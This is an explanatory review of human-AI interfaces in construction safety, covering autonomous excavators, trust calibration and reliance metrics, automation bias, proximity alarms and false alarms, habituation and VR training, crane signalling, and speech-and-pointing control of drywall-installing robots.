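# Human-AI interfaces in safety-critical construction work

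## Who relies on AI on a building site, and what appropriate reliance means

Construction firms use artificial intelligence (AI) to warn workers of danger, move machines and materials, check designs and rank risks. A human-AI interface is whatever carries information between such a system and the people around it, such as a siren, a spoken instruction, a hand signal, a lamp on a machine or a percentage on a screen. Because a misread signal on a building site can kill, people there need to know when to act on a system's output and when to check or disregard it.

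Much of the AI on building sites is used for decision preparation, in which a system analyses a situation and proposes or ranks options, and a person decides. Workers get alarms when a vehicle comes close, and help from robots that carry materials or lay bricks. They often have only seconds to respond, and their hands are full. Managers get forecasts, hazard reports based on site photographs, and estimates for planning renovations. A manager who doubts a hazard report can usually check the spot in person. Engineers get accident risk scores and checks of designs, such as whether a scaffold is safe. They can redo the calculations if they have time and the system provides the necessary data.

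Conditions on building sites make any interface hard to use. Chang and Hasanzadeh (2024), in *Toward a Framework for Trust Building between Humans and Robots*, point to noise that interferes with speech, and to surroundings that change too much for workers and robots to keep a fixed distance from each other. Several crews work at once, under deadlines that carry financial penalties, and physical fatigue impairs judgement. The crews often have different employers, so the firm that bought a system may have trained only some of the people who encounter it. They may not share a language. Gloves make touchscreens awkward to use, and ear defenders muffle alarms. Because the surroundings change, a robot that performs consistently indoors may perform inconsistently on a site, so how much trust it deserves can change from day to day.

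### Excavators without operators

In August 2026 Bedrock Robotics put excavators to work on US projects with nobody in the cab, as Obando (2026) reported in *Bedrock Robotics deploys fully autonomous excavators on jobsites*. Former engineers of the self-driving-car firm Waymo founded the San Francisco company in 2024. BDC Network's *Fully automated excavators deployed on construction jobsites* lists three sites: a water treatment facility in Nevada, a large earthwork site in Texas, and a civil engineering project where the contractor has to move 1.2 million cubic yards of earth. A site manager sets the initial plan. The system then senses its surroundings, plans its own motion and digs. The company says the machines need no barriers around them. If a person or an unauthorised object comes too close, the excavator stops until the area is clear.

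Bedrock Robotics' technology chief, Kevin Peterson, told Oitzman (2026), in *Bedrock Robotics' first operator-free excavator deployments take off*, that the machines work around people, that water trucks drive up to them, and that the system monitors its own progress and will "call home if it gets stuck". The machines first went through a year of testing under human supervision. By late October, the excavators had been doing paid work since mid-August, and contractors in states including Minnesota, Florida and Virginia had signed up, according to Dina (2026) in *Bedrock Robotics raises $600M at a $4.1bn valuation for robot diggers*.

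These safety claims come from the company. Neither BDC Network nor Oitzman gives a stopping distance or an error rate, or describes what a person on foot sees or hears before the machine stops. The last omission matters most here, because a labourer who has to pass an excavator with an empty cab can't wave and wait for an operator to look up, as they could with a manned one, and has only the machine's signals to help them decide whether to rely on the automatic stop.

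### Trust, reliance and calibration

The usual definition of trust in this field comes from Lee and See's influential 2004 model of trust in automation, which treats trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person could be harmed. Reliance is whether the person then follows, checks or ignores the system's output. Trust and reliance can easily differ. A carpenter may distrust a proximity alarm but obey it because the foreman is watching, or trust it but fail to hear it through ear defenders. Employers can also require workers to use a system whatever they think of it, as Lucas, Becerik-Gerber and Roll (2024) note in *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems*.

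Trust calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. Researchers also use the term for the process of reaching that match, which is mostly how Chang and Hasanzadeh use it. Overtrust is more trust than the system's performance warrants, and undertrust is less. Lucas and colleagues illustrate both with a factory robot. A worker who believes the robot will detect and avoid people, when it has no such function, overtrusts it and may get hurt. If the function exists and works, a worker who keeps well away from the robot undertrusts it and loses time. Overtrust is also the more dangerous error for someone walking past an autonomous excavator, because it could kill them, while undertrust would only lead them to take a detour.

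Lee and See also use the term resolution for how closely changes in trust follow changes in capability. If a detection system works well in daylight and badly in dust, a worker whose trust always matches its average performance has poor resolution, because that trust is too low in daylight and too high in dust.

Designers mostly try to improve calibration by giving people more information. Transparency is the extent to which a system shows what it is doing, why, and how certain its output is. An explanation is narrower and covers only why a system produced a particular output, for example by estimating how much each input contributed to a prediction (feature attribution). A projected arrow that shows where an excavator is about to swing adds transparency, but it is not an explanation because it doesn't show why the excavator will swing there.

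More information about an AI system does not always help its users. Chang and Hasanzadeh cite work in which transparency added to people's mental load, which is already high on a building site. Lucas and colleagues cite an experiment in which explanations made people more likely to trust a system whether or not it was right, which raises trust without improving its calibration.

### Three ways to measure trust

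Researchers measure trust by giving participants questionnaires, watching their choices, or recording their body signals. Questionnaires are easy to use, but participants normally fill them in after the task, when they have forgotten details and may lean towards the answers they think the experimenter wants.

Researchers can gauge trust in real time by noting whether people hand a task over to a robot, how often they take its advice and how quickly they do so. They can also look for small precautions. In one study, people put both hands under an object that a robot was passing to them, in case it fell. But such behavior may not reflect trust, since people follow advice for many other reasons.

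Body signals include brain activity, heart rate, skin conductance and eye movements. They can be recorded without interrupting workers or relying on self-report. But no single signal corresponds to trust alone, and physical labour disturbs the recordings, especially those of brain activity.

Research on trust in construction robots and automation has relied mostly on questionnaires. Chang and Hasanzadeh reviewed 115 studies of human trust in robots and automation from 2010 to 2023, only seven of which concerned construction. Of those seven, five used questionnaires, one recorded brain signals, and one was a literature review. None examined how workers adjust their trust as a robot's performance changes.

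Trust questionnaires can miss overreliance on AI. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026), a medical pilot study with mostly nurses as participants, measured stated trust separately from the decision to accept or reject a recommendation. Average trust was lower for wrong recommendations than for right ones, so the ratings alone would have suggested decent calibration, but participants still accepted half of the wrong recommendations. The study suggests that people may accept wrong recommendations because the advice looks plausible, accepting it saves effort, and checking it may be difficult. The study was small and used short written cases, so the figure of one half may not hold in other settings.

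### Scoring reliance with two rates

Appropriate reliance means following a system when it is right and declining to follow it when it is wrong. To score it, an evaluator has to keep those two situations apart. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, a study of AI advice in military target identification, do this by sorting responses into four outcomes. A person can follow correct advice, reject correct advice, follow incorrect advice or reject incorrect advice. Two rates summarise the result:

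- the rate when right: correct recommendations followed, divided by all correct recommendations;
- the rate when wrong: wrong recommendations followed, divided by all wrong recommendations.

A good user relies on the AI's output often when it is right and rarely when it is wrong. The difference between these two rates measures discrimination, the user's ability to tell good output from bad.

Take an invented system that makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right and 20 wrong, and four people who use it.

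| User | Right advice followed (of 80) | Wrong advice followed (of 20) | Rate when right | Rate when wrong | Appropriate responses (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows everything | 80 | 20 | 100% | 100% | 80 |
| Follows nothing | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 20 |
| Follows three in four, at random | 60 | 15 | 75% | 75% | 65 |
| Discriminates | 70 | 5 | 87.5% | 25% | 85 |

The person who follows everything and the person who follows nothing both have a gap of zero, because neither distinguishes good advice from bad. The last two users, the random follower and the discriminating user, each follow the system 75 times in 100, so an evaluator who counted only how often people followed the advice would score them the same. But the random follower accepts 15 wrong recommendations, while the discriminating user accepts 5.

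If a friendlier voice leads the random follower to trust the system more, and both rates rise from 75% to 90%, the gap is still zero. The user now accepts 12 more right recommendations and 3 more wrong ones, so appropriate responses rise from 65 to 74. Even a count of correct decisions would make the new voice look like an improvement, but only because the system is right most of the time. A rise in average trust doesn't show that users have become better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones.

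Counting decisions also treats every mistake as equally bad, but on a building site some mistakes are worse than others. Suppose rejecting a right recommendation does one unit of harm, such as a delay, and following a wrong one does *c* units. Following every recommendation then does 20*c* units of harm, following none does 80, and the discriminating user's decisions do 10 + 5*c*. Following none is therefore less harmful than following all of them once *c* exceeds 4, and less harmful than the discriminating user's decisions once *c* exceeds 14. Where one piece of bad advice can bring down a scaffold, a system that is right 80% of the time may not be worth consulting unless its users can catch nearly all of its errors.

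Calculating the two rates requires knowing which recommendations were right. An experimenter can arrange that, but on a working site the answer may come late or never, and Chang and Hasanzadeh name this as a main obstacle to detecting overtrust as it happens. Silence must also count as output, because an alarm that stays quiet amounts to a recommendation to carry on. Agreement is weak evidence of reliance, since an engineer who had already rejected a design was not relying on the software that rejected it too. The better experiments therefore record a person's own judgement before showing the advice.

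### Automation bias in other fields

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated output and discount evidence against it. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) explain in *Stuck on Suggestions* that it produces two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a worker steps behind a reversing truck because no alarm sounded. In a commission error, a person acts on incorrect output.

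Rosbach and colleagues tested 28 pathology experts, who estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts first worked alone and then, at least two weeks later, with AI estimates in view. They had limited time for half of the images. The AI improved their performance overall, but in about 7% of cases it led them to abandon a correct judgement for a wrong one. Earlier medical studies had found rates of 6% to 11%. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. Experts with more professional experience depended less on the AI.

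An older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found a far stronger effect. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Real products may err less often than this simulated one, so the effect may not be the same size in practice. The opening run of correct suggestions is the most relevant detail for construction, because a crew whose new system works perfectly in its first weeks has similar reason to stop checking it.

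Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. Participants had seconds to classify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, which the experimenters attributed to an AI or to a human analyst, and could change their answer. In the easier rounds, where careful inspection was enough to identify the aircraft, the public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. The groups' stated trust in AI would not have predicted this difference, as it was almost the same, at 0.61 for the cadets and 0.59 for the public on a scale from 0 to 1.

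Kahn and colleagues tentatively suggest that the cadets' training explains the gap. Skill at the task may also explain it. In the practice rounds, the cadets classified 77% of the aircraft correctly and the public 52%, which is close to chance. People who can see the answer themselves need less advice. If skill does explain the gap, the best protection against a bad design check may be an engineer who could have done the check by hand.

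The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work, or when they viewed AI more favourably. According to the report, the strength of automation bias also appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. None of these experiments took place on a building site, so their percentages are a poor guide to what masons or site managers would do. But the conditions that made people worse at catching errors are common in construction. Checking a hazard report may mean climbing four storeys of scaffold, which is much more work than correcting a label on a screen.

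### Do older models of trust still fit?

Lee and See had in mind machines, such as assembly-line arms, that only exchange task information with people. Lucas and colleagues argue that Lee and See's model needs revising for systems that converse, negotiate and act as assistants or co-workers. They keep the model's three grounds for trusting a machine: its purpose (what its makers intended), its process (whether its methods suit that purpose) and its performance (whether it succeeds in practice). Lee and See discussed calibration mainly for performance. Lucas and colleagues extend it to purpose and process, so a worker can be right about how well a robot works but wrong about whether its designers considered worker safety.

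They add that people tend to assume initially that a machine is close to perfect, so its first visible error can push trust from too high to too low. A human-like appearance reduces this drop in trust, because people expect less of a machine that looks human. Fluent conversation from a machine that looks like a machine makes the drop larger. In an earlier experiment by Lucas and others, a robot gave advice that was always correct but made superficial slips, such as repeating itself. People who had enjoyed a smooth, friendly chat with the robot beforehand trusted it less after the slips than people who had not. Giving a site robot small talk could therefore lead workers to undertrust it even when its advice is correct.

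Lucas and colleagues' paper is theoretical. It describes the average worker and sets aside differences in experience, which Rosbach and Dratsch both found to be important. Its model covers only automated co-workers, meaning machines that do a job a person used to do, and leaves out tools such as sensors. It therefore applies to an excavator with an empty cab but probably not to a proximity alarm. Lee and See's older concern with performance still covers most of the mistakes a worker can make with an alarm.

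## Warning alarms for workers near machines and traffic

Between 2011 and 2021, vehicles, equipment and other objects that struck workers caused about 1,800 deaths and more than 167,000 injuries, according to US government figures in Texas A&M's *Can virtual reality and AI help construction workers avoid accidents?* (2026). Warning alarms are commonly used to prevent such accidents.

### How a proximity warning works

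A proximity warning system measures how far a person is from a hazard and triggers a signal when that distance falls below a threshold. It may measure this distance with a radio tag in a helmet, a magnetic field around the machine, radar or a camera. The signal may be a siren, a lamp, or a beep or vibration from a wristband. Some systems also warn the machine's operator or slow the machine down.

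An alarm threshold set in metres gives workers less warning of faster machines. If a truck reverses at 2 metres per second, a 10-metre threshold gives the worker five seconds. At 4.5 metres per second, or about 10 miles per hour, it gives little more than two. A threshold set in seconds accounts for speed, because the system divides the distance by the speed at which the gap is closing. But this requires a good estimate of speed and direction, and a truck driving past a worker may not be closing the gap until it turns.

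Any alarm threshold misses some dangers and triggers warnings for some harmless movements, because the two can look the same to a sensor a few seconds beforehand. Moving the threshold outwards reduces missed dangers but increases false alarms (warnings given when there is no danger). Zhou and Xu (2025), in *Examining Factors of Human-AI Trust*, note that most alert systems have low alarm thresholds because a missed danger is usually far worse than a false alarm.

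### Why most alarms can be false

On a hypothetical site, people pass a machine 10,000 times, and 10 of those passes are dangerous. A warning system that detects 95% of the dangerous passes and also sounds on 5% of the safe ones would on average give 9.5 real alarms and about 500 false ones (5% of 9,990). About 98% of its alarms would be false, even though it classifies 95% of passes correctly, because safe passes outnumber dangerous ones by 999 to 1.

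The table adds two other thresholds for the same machine, also with invented rates.

| Threshold | Dangers detected | Safe passes that set off an alarm | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Dangers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 70% | 1% | 7 | 100 | 6.5% | 3 |
| Middle | 95% | 5% | 9.5 | 500 | 1.9% | 0.5 |
| Far | 99% | 15% | 9.9 | 1,499 | 0.7% | 0.1 |

Moving from the middle threshold to the near one prevents 400 false alarms but adds 2.5 missed dangers, and more than nine in ten alarms are still false. For half the alarms to be real while the system still detects 95% of dangers, it could sound on only about one in a thousand safe passes. That would require a better sensor, because moving the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other.

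The term "false-alarm rate" can be confusing because it can mean either the share of safe passes that set off an alarm, which is 5% at the middle threshold, or the share of alarms that are false, which is 98%. A supplier could quote the 5% figure even though 98% of the alarms the crew gets are false.

A worker who ignored every alarm from this machine would be right 98% of the time, but would also ignore nearly every danger. Looking round takes perhaps two seconds, so checking all 510 alarms would take 17 minutes, which is worthwhile to catch nine or ten dangerous passes. Appropriate reliance on this alarm therefore means looking up every time, even though it is nearly always wrong. It is difficult to get people to keep doing this.

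### A fall detector on real projects

*A GRU-Based Model for Detecting Common Accidents of Construction Workers* (Dzeng, Watanabe and colleagues, 2024) describes how a wearable accident detector performed outside the laboratory. The detector uses motion sensors to recognise when a worker has stumbled, fallen or lost consciousness. It reports accidents rather than warning of them, but as with warning alarms, the events it must detect are rare.

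While people laid tiles on a mock scaffold, the team's first version detected every fall and classified 99.9% of safe moments correctly, but 11.5% of its alarms were false. Dzeng and colleagues concluded that the share of alarms that are correct is a better guide to usefulness on site than the share of safe moments classified correctly, because safe moments are so numerous that almost any detector scores well on them.

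A later version detected at least 95% of direct falls in the laboratory. In a field trial, 25 workers on three riverbank projects and 10 on a building project wore it. Nobody had an accident, so the many alarms during normal work were all false. Walking on gravel and going down stairs set off the stumble alarm, and riding a motorcycle over rough ground could set off the fall alarm. Sitting down to rest triggered the alarm for unconsciousness, and so did leaving a vest, with its sensors attached, on a table during a meeting. The paper does not give the number of false alarms or the length of the trial.

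The researchers then trained a neural network on movements it was likely to misclassify. Thirty students walked over gravel and slopes, climbed stairs, rode motorcycles over speed bumps, fell onto a padded floor and sat motionless for at least half a minute. For falls from a height, the researchers dropped a weighted plush doll with a smartphone attached. They trained the network on data from 25 of the students and tested both detectors on the other five.

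| Simulated event | New model: detected | New model: false alarms | Old model: detected | Old model: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall | 10 of 10 | 3 | 4 of 10 | 85 |
| Stumble | 19 of 20 | 35 | 13 of 20 | 124 |
| Loss of consciousness | 7 of 10 | 5 | 10 of 10 | 13 |

False alarms fell from 222 to 43. The five student recordings lasted only about nine minutes each, so that is still about one false alarm a minute, though the ground was chosen to provoke them. More than half of the new model's alarms were false even in a test with 40 staged accidents. On a site where months pass between accidents, nearly all of its alarms would be false. The paper reports no trial of the new model on a building site.

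### What false alarms do to trust

Zhou and Xu tested how false alarms affect trust in a simulated crane task. Twenty-four students, 12 men and 12 women, used a remote control to lift objects with a toy tower crane 132 centimetres high. A tablet beside them played video of the area under a crane hook and sounded an alarm six times in each run of about five minutes. After each alarm, the students checked the screen to see whether it was real, meaning a worker was passing under the hook. They then rated their trust in the system from 1 to 10, based on all the alarms so far.

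Two of the six alarms in each run were false for half the students, and four were false for the rest. Over three runs, average trust was 7.1 in the group with fewer false alarms and 5.1 in the other. Neither gender nor the students' initial acceptance of the technology made a significant difference.

Trust fell, as it should have, but the experiment cannot show whether it fell far enough. The share of real alarms halved, from two-thirds to one-third, while trust fell by 28%, and the points on the rating scale don't correspond to particular levels of reliability. The experiment also didn't measure reliance. The students were told to check the screen after every alarm, so the ratings can't be used to tell who would have stopped checking if given the choice. Even with the worse system, a third of alarms were real, compared with 2% on the invented machine above.

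### Responses on a working site

The best evidence on what workers do when an alarm sounds comes from a building project in Shanghai. *A field experiment of workers' responses to proximity warnings* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2016) followed 72 workers for 17 working days. A system tracked their positions and warned them when they came near stationary hazards. It gave 5,391 warnings, about 75 per worker.

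For each warning, the researchers compared the worker's position and the time when it sounded with the position and time at which the worker came closest to the hazard. They used limits of two metres and two seconds to judge whether the worker had responded. Workers generally responded actively, and they responded to a high percentage of warnings in areas that the researchers had rated as high-risk. Carpenters took longer than ironworkers to respond in hazardous areas.

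These results are more encouraging than calculations of false alarms would suggest. One reason may be that there were few warnings. If everyone worked all 17 days, each person received four or five a day, while alarms on a road project can sound almost constantly. The hazards also did not move, so workers could learn where they were and why the warning sounded. However, a worker's movement away from a hazard does not prove that the warning caused the movement, since a carpenter may turn back because the job is done.

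Response rates can also help safety managers find outdated warnings. *Hierarchical Bayesian model of worker response to proximity warnings* describes a statistical model that estimates how often workers respond to the warning for each hazard, drawing partly on data from similar hazards. A low estimate may mean that the listed hazard is no longer valid or that the warning is not controlling it. The researchers tested the model in a preliminary 17-day field experiment. Managers would still need to visit the location before removing a warning, because workers may also ignore valid warnings they have heard too often.

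### Habituation

False alarms weaken people's responses by giving them a reason to doubt the system. Even without such a reason, people can respond less to a signal that recurs often, which is called habituation. *Measuring Habituation to Auditory Warnings Using Behavioral and Physiological Data* (2024) describes an experiment in a construction equipment simulator. Participants had to press the brake pedal whenever they heard a warning, and they braked more slowly as the warnings repeated. They probably didn't slow down because they had decided that some warnings didn't matter, since the task called for braking every time, but tiredness may have played a part. Of the body signals recorded, skin conductance tracked the habituation best.

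*Road Construction Workers' Boredom Susceptibility, Habituation to Warning Alarms, and Accident Proneness* (Kim, Yan and colleagues, 2022) reports that in many fatal accidents in road work zones, the vehicle was moving slowly and its alarm was working, but the worker on foot did not notice it. The researchers reproduced this situation in virtual reality (VR) with 35 road workers from a US construction company, all of whom had taken official safety training.

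Each worker wore a headset and swept debris off a virtual road with a physical broom while a virtual street sweeper drove back and forth behind them. The sweeper's alarm grew louder as it approached. At 7.5 metres from the worker, the alarm stopped and the sweeper reversed. Eye trackers recorded whether the worker looked at the sweeper. After at least 10 approaches, if a worker had ignored more than three of the last five, they saw the sweeper run them over and the session ended. Otherwise, the session lasted 20 minutes.

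Two workers dropped out with motion sickness. The virtual sweeper ran over 21 of the remaining 33, although the researchers had told everyone to pay attention to the alarms. Boredom susceptibility, a low tolerance for routine and repetition, predicted how often workers looked round, but age and work experience did not. Each extra point on a boredom questionnaire scored from 0 to 10 was associated with a checking rate about 11 percentage points lower and with 1.92 times the odds of a virtual accident. A worker with a 50% chance of an accident would have about a 66% chance with a score one point higher.

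Kim and colleagues suggest tailoring safety training to personality, but the questionnaire would be a weak basis for deciding who may work near vehicles. With so few participants, the true multiplier could plausibly lie between 1.18 and 3.79. The boredom score correctly identified whether a worker had had an accident in 73% of cases, but predicting an accident for everyone would have been right in 64%.

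Workers who had an accident said afterwards that they had come to think the sweeper moved in a cycle and would not hurt them. It had turned back every time before, so their inattention came partly from trusting it, as in the mammogram experiment.

### Fewer and stronger warnings

One remedy is to leave out warnings that the worker does not need. Chan, Louis and Albert (2020), in *Incorporating Worker Awareness in the Generation of Hazard Proximity Warnings*, account for a worker's field of view so that the system need not sound an alarm for a hazard the worker is already facing. They tested the idea on a virtual mannequin with a cone-shaped sensor on its head, and then on one person wearing a prototype, but did not follow a crew over time. One risk is that a worker can face a truck while thinking about something else, and the system would then not sound an alarm that the worker needed.

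Other researchers have tried to make each warning harder to miss. Workers notice a fixed siren more slowly the farther away they stand, and site noise can drown it out. A smartwatch stays with the worker and can vibrate as well as beep. In *Principal Attributes of Wearable Warning Alarms to Promote Roadway Worker Safety*, Lu and Ergan (2025) tested different smartwatch alarms in VR with simulated traffic. They used a form of feature attribution to estimate how much each property of the alarm affected people's reactions. Signal type and duration mattered most, and people often reacted more safely to sound and vibration together in 350-millisecond pulses.

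Lu, Ergan and Ozbay (2025) report a closely related experiment in *Reinforcement learning-based optimal control of wearable alarms for consistent roadway workers’ reactions*. They had 22 people, only eight of whom had construction experience, install a traffic sensor on a virtual urban highway. When a simulated car sped past or entered the work zone, the participant's watch gave one of 12 alarm patterns, which varied in signal type, pulse length and number of pulses. The researchers recorded whether the participant moved away, turned their head or pressed a button within three seconds. They collected 255 reactions in sessions of about an hour, with no follow-up.

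#### Alarms that learn

Lu and colleagues then trained an alarm controller by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and learns from numerical rewards. Training on people would have taken too long, so they built a computer model of a worker from the 255 reactions and trained the controller on that.

The controller's inputs include the worker's position and gaze, the distance to the nearest vehicle, the number of earlier alarms and the most recent pattern. It uses these to estimate the reward for each of the 12 patterns and picks the best. In one version, it received 3.33 points each time the simulated worker moved away, turned their head or pressed the button, and lost 10 points if the worker did none of these. The controller learns only which pattern to use. A traffic hazard still triggers the alarm, so the method does not reduce false alarms.

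In the final test, the simulated worker showed all three reactions to 83% of the alarms and two of the three to the rest. Lu and colleagues take this as a sign that workers would not become desensitised, but their data cannot support that conclusion. The simulated worker is modelled on people who each received about 12 alarms in an hour, so it cannot reproduce what happens to someone who hears them for months. The controller also learned to rely most on the strongest pattern, two long pulses of sound and vibration, under every reward scheme the researchers tried, and people habituate to a pattern that is repeated often.

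Another weakness of the reward scheme is that it counts any reaction as a success. Every alarm in the experiment signalled a hazard, but real sensors also give false alarms, and the scheme would reward the controller for making workers react to those too. It could therefore make workers respond more to all alarms without helping them tell real ones from false ones.

#### Augmented-reality warnings

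Augmented reality (AR) adds computer graphics to a person's view of their surroundings, so a warning could appear in a worker's line of sight. In *Assessing Workers’ Neuro-physiological Stress Responses to Augmented Reality Safety Warnings*, Ardecania and Shoghli (2025) simulated such warnings in virtual reality while participants did light or moderately hard road maintenance. They recorded heart rate, skin conductance and brain activity during the tasks. Harder work produced more signs of stress. This matters for design because a warning may reach a worker who is already under strain. The results do not show whether AR warnings help people avoid vehicles, and the study did not measure lasting effects on a site.

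### Simulated accidents as training

Kim and several co-authors have also tried using the virtual accident to train workers, instead of changing the alarm. In the first test, described in *Reducing Risk Habituation to Struck-By Hazards in a Road Construction Environment*, Kim, Anderson and Ahn (2021) had 32 students do the road-sweeping task twice, a week apart. Half of the students had worked on a construction site.

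In the first session, 24 of the 32 students had a virtual accident. Those 24 looked round at the approaching sweeper 38% of the time in that session and 70% of the time a week later. The other eight went from 71% to 78%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Even after the training, 10 of the 24 had another accident in the second session.

The experiment has a serious weakness because it had no control group of equally inattentive students. Inattention triggered most of the accidents, so the least attentive students received the treatment, and some of them might have improved on a second attempt anyway. They also knew by then that they could be run over in the program, and may have become more careful in the game without becoming more alert to alarms in general.

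Kim, Grégoire and colleagues (2023), in *Virtual accident curb risk habituation in workers by restoring sensory responses*, addressed that last objection in a study of 31 experienced construction workers. Twenty had a virtual accident. A week later, their checking rate was an estimated 50 to 74 percentage points higher, while the other 11 workers showed no significant change. The researchers recorded brain activity outside the VR task, as workers listened to a reversing alarm and a comparison sound. Before training, one early brain response was weaker for the alarm than for the comparison sound. After training, it no longer differed significantly between the two.

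This suggests that the accident changed how workers processed the alarm itself, not only how they played the game. However, the brain analysis covered only 19 people and again had no untrained group for comparison. Kim and colleagues also propose using several alarm sounds in random order so that workers do not get used to any one of them, but they did not test this.

The team has since taken the training to live highway work zones. Texas A&M reports that road workers who had completed it spent more time looking towards approaching traffic. This is the most relevant result for safety because it comes from real workers near real traffic. The researchers followed up only about one to two weeks after training, according to ASME's *Immersive Tech on the Alert*, which also quotes Kim as saying that longer studies are needed. Neither article gives the number of workers in the field study.

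Kim told ASME that the time needed to train large workforces on a few headsets is a bigger obstacle than the price of the equipment. Kim is therefore developing an AR system in which a worker photographs the work area, an AI model looks for hazards, and the system shows a simulated accident at that spot. If the model flags hazards that aren't there, the training could itself cause false alarms.

Published evidence indicates that experiencing one virtual accident can make people look around more often for a week or two. The studies measured attention and did not compare accident rates between trained and untrained crews, so it is still unknown whether the training prevents real accidents. This evidence supports a narrower claim than the one Kim made in an interview with Obando (2026), in *How AI could reduce struck-bys in road work zones*, that training based on VR and AI "should not be viewed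 as an experimental technology anymore".

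## Spoken instructions and hand signals to construction robots

When workers instruct a construction robot by speech or gesture, the main danger is that it makes a movement nobody asked for. Crews already face this danger when they direct cranes, because the operator often cannot see the load. Their crane protocols are a useful standard for these robots, since the same people will be giving the instructions.

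### How crews direct a crane

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires a signal person when a crane operator cannot see the load's whole path or landing place. Under OSHA's *Signals* (2012), only one person may direct a crane at a time, and that person gives directions from the operator's point of view. A spoken signal has three parts in a fixed order: the function and direction, the distance or speed, and the function again with a stop command. "Swing right, 20 feet, swing stop" would fit this pattern.

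In OSHA's *Standard Hand Signals*, the signal person points a forearm and index finger upwards and makes small circles to have a load hoisted. The same circles with the arm pointing down mean lower. Holding one arm out sideways, palm down, and swinging it back and forth means stop. Doing this with both arms means emergency stop.

When the operator cannot see the signaller, the two communicate by radio. The Construction Plant-hire Association's *Radio Communication for Lifting Operations* (2022), a British guide, tells operators to repeat each command, a practice called read-back, to show that they have received and understood it. For fine positioning, the signaller keeps saying "lower" for as long as the load should move. If the voice cuts out before the final "stop", the operator knows that the radio has failed and stops the crane.

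Stop commands have looser rules than movement commands. OSHA requires anyone who notices a safety problem to give a stop signal, and the operator must obey it "irrespective of who gives it". On British crane radios, operators ignore any command that does not begin with a call sign, except "stop". Similarly, the railway rules in *Safety-related communications methodology* require train drivers and signallers to repeat safety messages except in an emergency. The looser rules make sense because a mistaken stop usually only delays work, whereas a misunderstood movement can crush someone.

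Small teams need protocols too. Network Rail's *Control risks* reports that in September 2010, on a British railway site with only two people present, a machine operator reversed over the person directing the machine after a miscommunication.

### From a sentence to a drywall panel

*Natural Language Instructions for Intuitive Human Interaction with Robotic Assistants* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that turns an English instruction into a robot's movements. The researchers, who developed it mainly at the University of Michigan, intend it for speech but tested it with typed text. In the tests, a simulated robot arm hung drywall panels on a wall frame of 13 vertical studs, choosing from nine panels in three sizes. A table of building data gave the number and position of every panel and stud.

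One instruction told the robot to install the rightmost panel on the stud "second to the left" of stud 500109. The system processed it in four steps:

1. A language model labelled each word. "Rightmost" received a label for the panel's position, while "second to the left" and "500109" received labels for the stud's position. Words that identified nothing, such as "install", received a neutral label.
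2. Fixed rules looked up the labelled words in the building data. The rightmost panels were four feet square, and the stud two places to the left of 500109 was 500107.
3. The system recorded the panel, the stud and the placement. This history allows a later instruction to refer to "the previous one".
4. Motion-planning software moved the arm, checked for collisions and placed the panel.

The researchers wrote 1,584 instructions, drawing on installation videos and earlier studies. They used 1,268 to train the language models, 158 to choose the best one and 158 to test it. The best model, a version of Google's BERT, labelled every word correctly in 157 of the 158 test instructions, or 99.37%. In the other instruction, it swapped a panel's width and length.

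Accuracy per word can hide failures, because one wrong label can send a panel to the wrong stud. An alternative model, trained on the least data, labelled 96% of words correctly but only 49% of whole instructions. Instructions averaged about 25 words, so even a low error rate per word left many of them with at least one mistake.

Most confusions involved words with more than one use. "Middle" could describe a panel in the middle pile or the middle line of a stud, and "most left" could refer to a panel or a stud. BERT trained on the smallest dataset mistook the bottom row for the top row in 11 of 16 cases.

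The 99.37% figure applies to clean text about one simple wall. It reflects one error in 158 instructions, so the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 3.5%. Even at the measured rate, a crew that gave 200 instructions a day would average more than one error a day. Site noise would add transcription errors.

The test also left out a common mistake, forgetting part of an instruction. Every test instruction identified a panel and a stud. If an instruction did not mention placement, the system assumed that the panel should stand upright with its left edge on the left side of the stud. A worker who wanted a different placement but forgot to say so would get this default without a warning. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the system has no two-way communication, so workers cannot step in when the robot runs into difficulty.

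### Pointing, speaking and a language model that replies

*Integrating Large Language Models with Multimodal Virtual Reality Interfaces* (Park, Menassa and Kamat, 2024) presents a VR interface in which a language model replies to the worker before the robot moves. The worker wears a headset and speaks, and speech-recognition software transcribes the words. The worker can also point a handheld controller at a panel or stud, and the software adds that object's number to the text, so that "Install this here" becomes a complete instruction. The pointing is reliable partly because the system doesn't need a camera to recognise the worker's hand.

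OpenAI's GPT-4 restates the instruction, including the object numbers, and asks the worker whether it is correct. The virtual robot starts only after the worker answers and then clicks a button marked "Approval". If the instruction is incomplete, the model is supposed to ask for the missing part instead of guessing.

Twelve construction workers in Michigan, all men, with an average of almost 20 years in the industry, used the interface to hang four panels with speech alone and with speech and pointing. Pointing shortened the average command from 8.27 words to 6.65, and eight of the 12 preferred the combination. But pointing did not clearly make the work easier. Average workload ratings differed by half a point or less on a five-point scale, and speech alone scored slightly higher for ease and intuitiveness. Park and colleagues suggest that the task may have been too simple to reveal a difference.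 One worker who preferred speech alone found pointing redundant.

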